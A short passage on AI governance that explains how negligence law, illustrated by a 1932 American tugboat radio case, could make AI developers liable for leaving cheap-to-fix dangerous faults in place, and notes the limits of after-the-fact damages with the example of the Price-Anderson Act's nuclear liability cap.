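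Courts can also put pressure on developers without any new agency. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew of a dangerous fault and had a cheap correction might be liable for leaving it in place, even if its competitors did the same. But courts normally award damages only after the harm, and compensation may not cover all of it. In the nuclear industry, for example, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry must pay for an accident, and the damage can far exceed the cap.
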